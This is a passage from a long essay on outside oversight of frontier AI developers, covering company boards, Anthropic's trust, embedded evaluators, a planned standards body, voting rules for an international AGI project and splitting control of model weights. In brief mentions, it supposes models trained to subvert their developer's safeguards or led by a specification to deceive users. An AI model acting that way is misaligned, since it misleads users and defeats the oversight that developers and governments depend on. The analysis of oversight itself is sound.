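A joint laboratory costs billions and may take years to negotiate. It is cheaper to leave development with an existing company and give outsiders some power over it. An oversight board is any body outside a developer's management that can see what the developer is doing, make appointments, or veto or stop its actions. It might be a charity that appoints the company's directors, a panel that hears appeals, or a team of auditors who work in the company's offices.

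Four questions help to judge such a board: whether it can see the relevant facts without waiting for managers to volunteer them, whether it can stop a decision or only criticise it, who can remove its members, and who pays it. A weak answer to one question can cancel a good answer to another. A board can't veto a product launch if it learns about it only afterwards, and a well-informed board may hesitate to use its veto if the chief executive can replace its members.

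### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits. They chose their own successors, and investors could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the company found that a breakdown of trust had caused it, rather than concerns about product safety.

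Altman was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but if they had persisted, they might have controlled a company with hardly any staff while its former employees carried on the same work at Microsoft. All but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

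Critics usually worry that boards like this will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and the staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such boards can also do too much, harming both investors and the boards' own cause. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded the next year by giving that firm what it needed to keep selling there indefinitely, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

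Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start possible competitors. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) In both cases the board had the formal authority to prevail but lost because somebody else controlled what the company needed to operate. Two companies are not much evidence, though, and the claim that OpenAI's directors defeated their own purpose is harder to support if they dismissed Altman for dishonesty rather than over safety.

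### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to challenge the change in court in return for certain conditions.

Under those conditions, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

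The Foundation can therefore stop a release, but it might be reluctant to. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors largely oversee themselves. Fried told her that Altman had selected the current board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not also company directors. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the US government's AI testing centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Foundation may also be reluctant because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, so holding back an important model could shrink the fund that pays for its charitable work.

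OpenAI neither chooses nor pays the attorneys general, and they can take it to court. But their offices have little capacity to examine an AI model, and they can change the terms. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do that because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Company law normally lets only stockholders elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this serves the public poorly when a technology could greatly help or harm people who have no contract with the company. Anthropic therefore issued a special class of stock, called Class T, to a trust run by people with no financial interest in the company. The stock lets the trust elect some of the directors, and over time the trust gained the right to elect a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms,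 choose their successors, and receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. That makes a repeat of OpenAI's crisis less likely, but would also slow down a board with good reason to act.

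In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined its board, giving Trust-appointed directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, left in May. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, then went through the public record and counted three Trust appointees among six directors. He also found only three trustees instead of five: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a specialist in national security; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought these three covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of an AI. Christiano, who worked on that danger, had been one of the first five trustees.

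A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presents this as a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong, and says that the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. The Trust's designers add, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), that this power protects stockholders. An early critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that outsiders did not know the terms on which stockholders could overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, later examined one version of the company's charter. Under that version, changing certain provisions about the Trust required either separate majorities among different groups of investors or 85% of the general voting power, not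 counting the Trust's own stock.

Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a kill switch and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them have a reason to compromise, but they may compromise too readily and do too little.

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 also gives the founders a strong position. A company called Founder LLC will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can outvote all public investors combined. Buyers of the ordinary Class A shares get the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

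In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Fried and Reiter analysed the failsafe as protecting investors from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, it would now also protect the company's managers, including the founders who run it, from the trustees.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the Trust elects most of its board, so its nominating committee does not have to be independent. Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The founders' special share will lapse once enough of them have left, which would give the Trust more power. Mowshowitz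 expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals over individual posts. The board has about twenty members from many countries, including former judges, journalists and a former prime minister. Meta funds it through a separate trust, to which it initially gave $130 million that it cannot take back. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for ruling against Meta. On the last two of the four questions, the board is the best protected body in the group.

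The board's power is much narrower. Meta must obey the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject broader recommendations. In 2023 the board ruled that Facebook should take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. The board had no vote on either change, and later criticised the company for announcing them hastily.

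Meta also controls much of what the board can see. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two others only in part. The board later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

This arrangement would be an awkward fit for AI. An appeals panel could rule that a chatbot had treated a user unfairly, and the developer could correct that answer. But keeping a pledge to serve humanity depends on the AI's general aims, which the developer would still control. A ruling on one conversation is also weak evidence of how the AI will act in millions of others.

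### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators cannot stop the companies from doing anything, but they would have good access to them.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses.

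In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to many internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR needs no prior approval to publish.

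Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and may publish with redactions. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Bank regulators can also impose penalties, whereas METR can put pressure on Anthropic mainly by publishing or leaving.

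On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see intermediate versions of a model, source code, and training and evaluation data. Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

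Mowshowitz approves of the four assessors but argues that a temporary, selective pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The rule about conversations seems to be a particular weakness. If an employee admitted that the company had departed from its published specification, Apollo would have information that outsiders lack, but it couldn't repeat the admission until it had documents or test results.

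### Promises among companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors are a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If so, the accord has already helped some outsiders gain access to OpenAI, though the company still decided whom to admit and on what terms.

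Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, define what voluntary safety promises require in practice, and decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory. The companies have not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of those planning it think the government's testing centre lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

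The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law requires most of them to belong to it, and it can fine them or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled inside the Trump administration. The companies have not explained how the Standards Authority would enforce its rules. It could therefore be funded by the firms it oversees, as FINRA is, but lack FINRA's legal authority to discipline them.

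Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed something stronger in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes his plan for a body with a majority of independent experts on its board, money from the laboratories and backing from Washington. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, similar to the one that regulates aircraft. Either plan would eventually let someone outside the companies stop a release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic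 May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

On 30 November Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on AI itself. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far a superintelligent system's abilities may exceed those of people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

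OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI has published its own scores over time.

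Developers could compare such scores if they all used the same text and made sure that no model had seen it in training. But perplexity doesn't measure whose interests a model serves. Two models could predict text equally well even if one put every person's interests first and the other put its owner's first. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) also points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

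OpenAI's argument for common rules is still a good one. The company says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have boards, the others will take the opportunities those companies give up.

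The table applies the four questions to the bodies that exist or that companies have planned in some detail. It leaves out the accord and the proposal of 30 November because neither has a board to assess.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove its members | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Mostly what managers reported | In law, almost anything; in practice, staff and investors reversed it | The directors themselves | OpenAI; independent directors held no shares |
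| OpenAI Foundation | Company business, through shared directors and an observer | The release of a model | Its own directors; attorneys general could go to court | Mainly its stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Trust | Certain major changes, of which it receives notice | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors | Trustees choose successors; a supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust | Unclear; trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic |
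| Meta's Oversight Board | What Meta supplies | Meta's decision on a single post | Trustees, for misconduct | A trust that Meta funds |
| METR at Anthropic | Many internal systems, but not model architecture | Nothing | METR picks its staff; Anthropic picks the evaluator | METR, from donations |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Still to settle | Still to settle | Still to settle | Probably its member companies |

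The attorneys general have the most independent power here, because their authority comes from the state. The Trust and the Oversight Board have legal rights, but a company created each of them and defined what it may do. Evaluators have independent knowledge but no authority over decisions. The accord, the Standards Authority as planned and OpenAI's proposal would bind companies only to their own promises or to one another, unless a government later gives these arrangements legal force.

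### Which claims a board could check

Supporters of boards can point out that a company can create one in months, using laws that courts already know how to apply. Delaware law expressly lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. A board can also observe the developer's work directly. Six METR employees inside Anthropic can probably learn more about its models than a foreign government's experts could from published reports, and Anthropic could admit them without first persuading the US and Chinese governments to agree.

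A board is better placed to check that the written target covers everyone than to check the other three claims in a pledge. It can ask for the complete model specification, including any unpublished instructions, and compare it with the public version. The board should not confuse the specification with the company's legal purpose, which is far too short to guide a model. Simon Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's "long term benefit".

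A board would need specialists with access to the training record to check that training used the written target. OpenAI's agreements allow for some of this access. Apollo's assignment includes looking for training that would have rewarded a model for subverting its developer's safeguards, but it doesn't include looking for training that favoured the company's owners. A board could ask evaluators to look for that as well, and to test whether the finished model pursues the target. The board would then rely on the evaluators' methods, and the public would need them to be free to report a bad result.

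A board does least to support the claim that nobody can later change the model alone. Like an inspector, it could object to a change but could not prevent one while the company's engineers hold the weights. Its consent would be necessary in practice only if it held something needed to use the weights.

A foreign rival would have a further reason for doubt, because it has no seat on any of these boards, and American companies, founders, investors or officials chose most of the people who do. METR's reports could give it some evidence, particularly where METR explains what Anthropic removed. For the rest, it would have to trust the trustees, who answer to nobody outside the company's structure, or two state attorneys general, who answer to the voters of Delaware and California.

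## Deciding who votes on the target, and by what majority

A rival government that has no say over an American company's board might get a vote in a joint project. How much that vote matters depends on rules that most proposals leave for later negotiation. William MacAskill, who helped to develop the Intelsat comparison, has written a full set, which appears with a plain-English draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where he works.

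MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He adds in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the plan. But his numbers are exact enough to work out who could outvote whom.

### The shares and the voting rules

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) make equipment or components that the most advanced chips depend on. Each founder would pay for the project and vote in proportion to its share.

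The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries "in good standing". These are countries that have not attacked the members and can show that they have not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. They would divide half of it equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

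Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). For MacAskill, the major decisions are what the model should aim at, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. The draft treaty's longer list includes choosing the company that builds the model, admitting members, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

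Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project day to day and other countries would influence only a small number of decisions, so that bureaucracy does not stall the project.

### When the United States could decide alone

Ordinary decisions need more than 50% of the votes, and the United States has 52%, so it wins every time. The other members could have 48% of the votes and still have no voting power, which is the ability to control outcomes. Autumn Lockwood Payton, a political scientist, notes that many studies have examined how votes in international bodies translate into voting power.

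The result of a major decision depends on whose shares carry votes, which the plan leaves unclear. It ties votes to equity, which suggests that the countries sharing the 10% reserve would vote. But the draft treaty offers non-members only part of the profits and lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Shares owned by companies carry no vote, and unsold shares presumably carry none either. If the project counts only the equity that carries votes, there are four main possibilities.

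| Who votes | Voting equity, as % of all equity | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

With 77% of the equity voting, the American share of the vote is 52/77, just above two-thirds. It would fall below two-thirds if other countries bought just over one percentage point of the equity on sale. If the reserve did not vote, they would have to buy more than 11 points, nearly half of what is available.

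The timing also favours the United States. The project would sell shares gradually to pay for successive training runs, so the American share of the votes would be highest at the beginning, when the members would have to agree on the first model specification.

The threshold might instead be two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries a vote. The United States would then always be 14.7 points short. The other founders have 15 points in total, so without outside support the United States would need almost all of those points.

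The plan's real protection is therefore the requirement that six founders agree. Even if the United States had two-thirds of the votes, it would need five of its eight partners to agree, so any four could stop it. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block a target that all of the Five Eyes wanted.

The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, gives an idea of how much difference this makes. It goes through every possible combination of yes and no votes and counts how often each voter could turn a win into a defeat by switching sides. Suppose the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. A major decision then passes if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders agree, which can happen in 93 ways. The United States is decisive in all 93. Each of the others is decisive in 35, the cases where exactly four of its seven fellow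 partners also agree. The United States has about 25% of the total power on this measure and each partner about 9%, with New Zealand equal to Japan. If the founders' agreement were not required, the United States would have all of it. (The index treats every combination as equally likely, which close allies would not be.)

The draft treaty leaves this requirement out. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. If only the founders voted, the United States could rewrite the treaty without any partner's support. The omission may well be a mistake in an informal draft, but diplomats would presumably negotiate over the treaty text, and the allies would need to notice what was missing.

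They would also need to decide how much of the model specification counts as major. MacAskill's main description counts its "fundamental aspects" as major, while the draft treaty counts only constraints on it. A project could ask the founders to vote on a page of constraints and let the United States settle a few hundred pages of detailed guidance by simple majority. That guidance might determine what the model does when a government's order conflicts with a user's rights, or when one country's gain is another's loss. If a simple majority also decides whether a clause is fundamental, the United States can choose which clauses its partners vote on.

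The plan doesn't specify what happens if no target wins enough support. In most organisations a failed vote leaves the existing rule in place, but a new project has no existing target. Training could stop until the members agreed, or go ahead under whatever text the managers had drafted. Because the United States would control the managers, a deadlock would help it if training went ahead and hurt it if training stopped.

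### Why the plan gives the United States so much

MacAskill thinks the likely alternative to an international project is that the United States dominates the technology by itself, through its companies, its government or both. He therefore accepts an American majority to get the United States to agree, and relies on the higher threshold to limit American power where misuse could do most harm.

He calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. China could join and buy shares but would not be a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chip production, to make it easier for China to join.

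A companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), gives a further reason for involving several governments. If the first AGI improved itself so quickly that whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else, the project that built it would in effect become a world government, and its founding rules would become a kind of constitution. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is possible enough to plan for, though they do not know how likely it is.

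The main worry is that one leader would use the AI to become a dictator. A simple model that illustrates the benefit of a coalition gives any democratic leader a 20% chance of wanting to become one. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance that they all want a dictatorship falls to 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

Under MacAskill's own plan, a major decision needs the support of six founders, so the risk in the model is 0.0064%. An ordinary decision needs only the United States, so the risk is 20%. The draft treaty omits the six-founder requirement, so major decisions also carry a 20% risk whenever the United States has two-thirds of the votes. The plan's protection against a dictator therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as major and on whether the treaty includes that requirement.

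The model also assumes that the leaders are independent, but founding members would be close allies with similar politics, and several depend on American troops for their defence. A commenter who posts as Ebenezer Dukakis replied to MacAskill and Hadshar that voters often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home, so one movement might win power in several countries at once. The real risk from six leaders is probably much higher than 0.0064%, though still lower than the risk from one.

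MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting weight to be fixed. If votes were based on population, a country could seize control by growing quickly, and after AGI it might do so by creating digital citizens or having robots raise children. They admit that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change, so they propose making the first arrangement temporary. The draft treaty calls for a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but it doesn't specify how the members would approve the new terms. If members treated the new terms as an amendment, the United States could refuse anything that reduced its share.

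### Whose target would result

The nine founding countries had about 762 million people in 2023, or 9.4% of the world population of about 8.09 billion estimated by the United Nations. Together they would own 67% of the equity, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed to adopt a target. They could therefore adopt one even if all other governments had voting shares, bought all the equity on sale and opposed it.

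The reserve would do little to change this. If every non-founding country were in good standing, India would receive about 1% of the equity. The United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would have 52%. Each American would in effect have about 200 times the weight of each Indian.

MacAskill and Hadshar accept this sort of inequality partly because they measure representation in orders of magnitude. Moving from one ruler to a democratic coalition raises the number of people represented from one to at least a hundred million, an increase of eight orders of magnitude. Including everyone else adds only about one more. They want to include enough different moral views that some decision-makers will be thoughtful and will have to compromise. A few hundred million people may serve that purpose nearly as well as eight billion, provided their views really differ.

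The argument is weaker if the aim is to keep a promise to everybody. A farmer in Bangladesh gains nothing from the first eight powers of ten if she is in the last one. Wealthy allied democracies also share many interests, for instance in patents, migration and trade, that conflict with those of poorer countries. Members of a coalition can disagree widely about abortion or taxes and still agree on who should own the results of AI research.

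The draft treaty commits the project to broadly beneficial AI, but the only specific content it gives for the model specification is that constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This is a much weaker condition than serving everyone. If the project's model allocated a scarce new medicine and always supplied the nine founders first, it would be loyal to no single country but would still neglect 90% of humanity. It could even favour the company that built it, since a company is neither a country nor a natural person.

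The weaker condition would still rule out the simplest kind of dictatorship, and governments with opposing interests could probably agree on it sooner than on how to weigh everyone's welfare. But it is not a humanity-wide target.

In the invented race example used earlier, even a rival that fully believed the pledge would stay out only if it thought the promised AI would be at least 80% as good as one of its own. China might well rate a model lower than that if its competitors had chosen the target. More evidence that the project had followed the target would not help, because China would be objecting to the target itself. Better representation in choosing the target could meet that objection, although China would still want proof that the project had followed it.

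Even if every government had a seat, many people would have no voice. Some governments do not speak for their citizens, and a dictator's delegate may vote on the target only as the dictator wishes. Elected governments change, and a minority can lose every election. Stateless people have no government to vote for them. MacAskill and Hadshar add future people, animals and possible digital minds, whom neither a democratic coalition nor a worldwide vote would represent.

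They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They take this as a reason to fear that worldwide voting would make authoritarian control more likely. The survey is only indirect evidence, though, because it asked people how their own country should be governed, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may strongly object to an AI that obeys a foreign one.

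### One state one vote, weighted votes and unanimity

If every state had one vote, the 129 smallest of the UN's 193 members could form a two-thirds majority with only about 8.7% of the world's people. That is slightly less than the nine founders' share, even though one vote per state would look fairer than the founders' plan. The 129 include Chad, Sweden and Cuba, so they would seldom vote together, and a target they all accepted might be reasonably fair. Blocking a decision would be easier than passing one, because the 65 smallest states could do it with less than 1% of the world's people.

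MacAskill and Hadshar make a similar objection when they defend weighted votes. They write that under equal voting, around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. On UN figures, the number of such countries is nearer 65 if one counts only member states, but the objection still holds.

A more serious difficulty is getting the United States to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which governments created to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining. Its council groups countries into chambers with different interests and requires a majority in each for many decisions. The overview, which its author calls a rough note, suggests that the United States stayed out because the members refused to weight votes. The United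 States also had other objections to the underlying treaty.

Weighted votes are common where members put in very different amounts of money. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, the largest economies have most of the votes. Changing the members' quotas, on which their votes depend, requires 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block a change alone. At ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, the European Union pays the most and has about 45% of the votes, while the other members have around 10% each. But ITER requires unanimity to choose its director-general, adopt a budget or admit a member.

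These organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to the founding agreement. By that standard, two-thirds is a low threshold for deciding what an AGI should aim at, since the IMF requires a larger majority to change a country's quota.

The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) give a reason not to simply raise the threshold. In *Voting rules in international organizations*, they argue that no common voting system both allows efficient decisions and protects every member's legitimate interests. According to Forethought's overview, they say a higher required majority makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but lets fewer members be outvoted and exploited. Under unanimity, no member can be exploited by a vote, but any one member can block a decision that all the others want.

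A slow decision about an AI's target can be dangerous. The members might discover that their specification leads the model to deceive users or to ignore people who lack internet access. They would then need to correct it quickly, but a high voting threshold that protects the minority would also make the correction harder to pass.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of the nine founders decides independently, with a 90% chance of supporting a genuine correction and a 30% chance of supporting a change that benefits some founders but harms other people.

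| Rule | Chance that the correction passes | Chance that the harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 90% | 30% |
| The United States and at least five other founders | 90% | 1.7% |
| All nine founders | 39% | 0.002% |

On these invented numbers, the six-founder rule blocks most harmful changes and barely reduces the chance of a correction. Unanimity blocks nearly all harmful changes but also blocks most corrections. The six-founder rule would do worse if the founders tended to want the same harmful things, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to get six governments to agree. Only founders vote, so each might be more than 30% likely to support a change that hurts everyone else.

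The members could instead make it easier to stop a model than to change its target. For instance, three founders might be enough to suspend a model when an examiner finds a serious fault, while a new target would still need six. MacAskill's plan partly does this by giving the leaders of every founding country access to a switch that shuts down the data centres, but that is a drastic way to object to one paragraph of the target. The plan makes deployment a major decision but doesn't specify what majority could withdraw a model already in use. If withdrawal counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could withdraw the model alone, while its partners would need US support to do so.

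Posner and Sykes suggest a more unusual system called quadratic voting, in which members use credits to buy votes on each question, and the price is the square of the number of votes bought. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and seven cost 49, so members spend heavily only on questions they care about. If 60 members each buy one vote for a proposal and 10 each buy seven against it, the proposal loses by 70 to 60. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea that a strong preference held by a few might outweigh a weak one held by many.

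Quadratic voting would help small countries that object strongly, if every country started with a fair number of credits. If countries bought credits with money, rich ones could outspend the others. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual for international organisations to adopt. It seems especially risky to try it first on a decision that might be hard to reverse.

### Asking the public

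A project could also ask people directly what the model should aim at. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with about 1,000 American adults. The participants used Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers kept statements that both groups tended to support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well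 in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories.

The exercise showed that a developer can turn the views of ordinary people into a written target and train a model on it, but everyone who took part was American, so the results don't establish what humanity wants. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would have, on average, about 178 Indians, 176 Chinese and 42 Americans, and would probably include no New Zealanders. Such a sample could include the views of people whose governments ignore them. But organisers would have to translate the questions into many languages, reach people without internet access, and protect those who might be punished for answering honestly.

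Seeking agreement between groups also tends to remove the hardest questions. The American participants disagreed about whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, so that principle was left out of the public constitution. People of most political views can agree that an AI should be honest and helpful, but a specification also has to settle what happens when their interests conflict. If the public version leaves those conflicts out, whoever writes the final text will decide them.

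The public's influence also depends on what the developer does with the result. Anthropic trained the public version as an experiment and kept control of the constitution for its commercial models. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. A joint project could give the public more influence by publishing the panel's principles and requiring the project's members to vote openly before rejecting any of them. MacAskill's draft treaty has no public panel and does not require the members to publish the specification they adopt.

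## Dividing control of the weights and the computers they run on

The country that hosts a joint project's computers can run or retrain the model as it likes if it has a usable copy of the weights, regardless of how the project's members vote. Joint custody is meant to prevent this by giving each of several independent parties, called custodians, something the model needs to run. If it works, it supports the fourth claim in a pledge, that no one can later change the model alone.

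### Splitting the key to a stored model

A developer can protect stored weights by encrypting them, which makes the file look like random data until someone applies the right key. The file may fill several terabytes, but the key is typically a number of up to 78 digits, which is much easier to divide.

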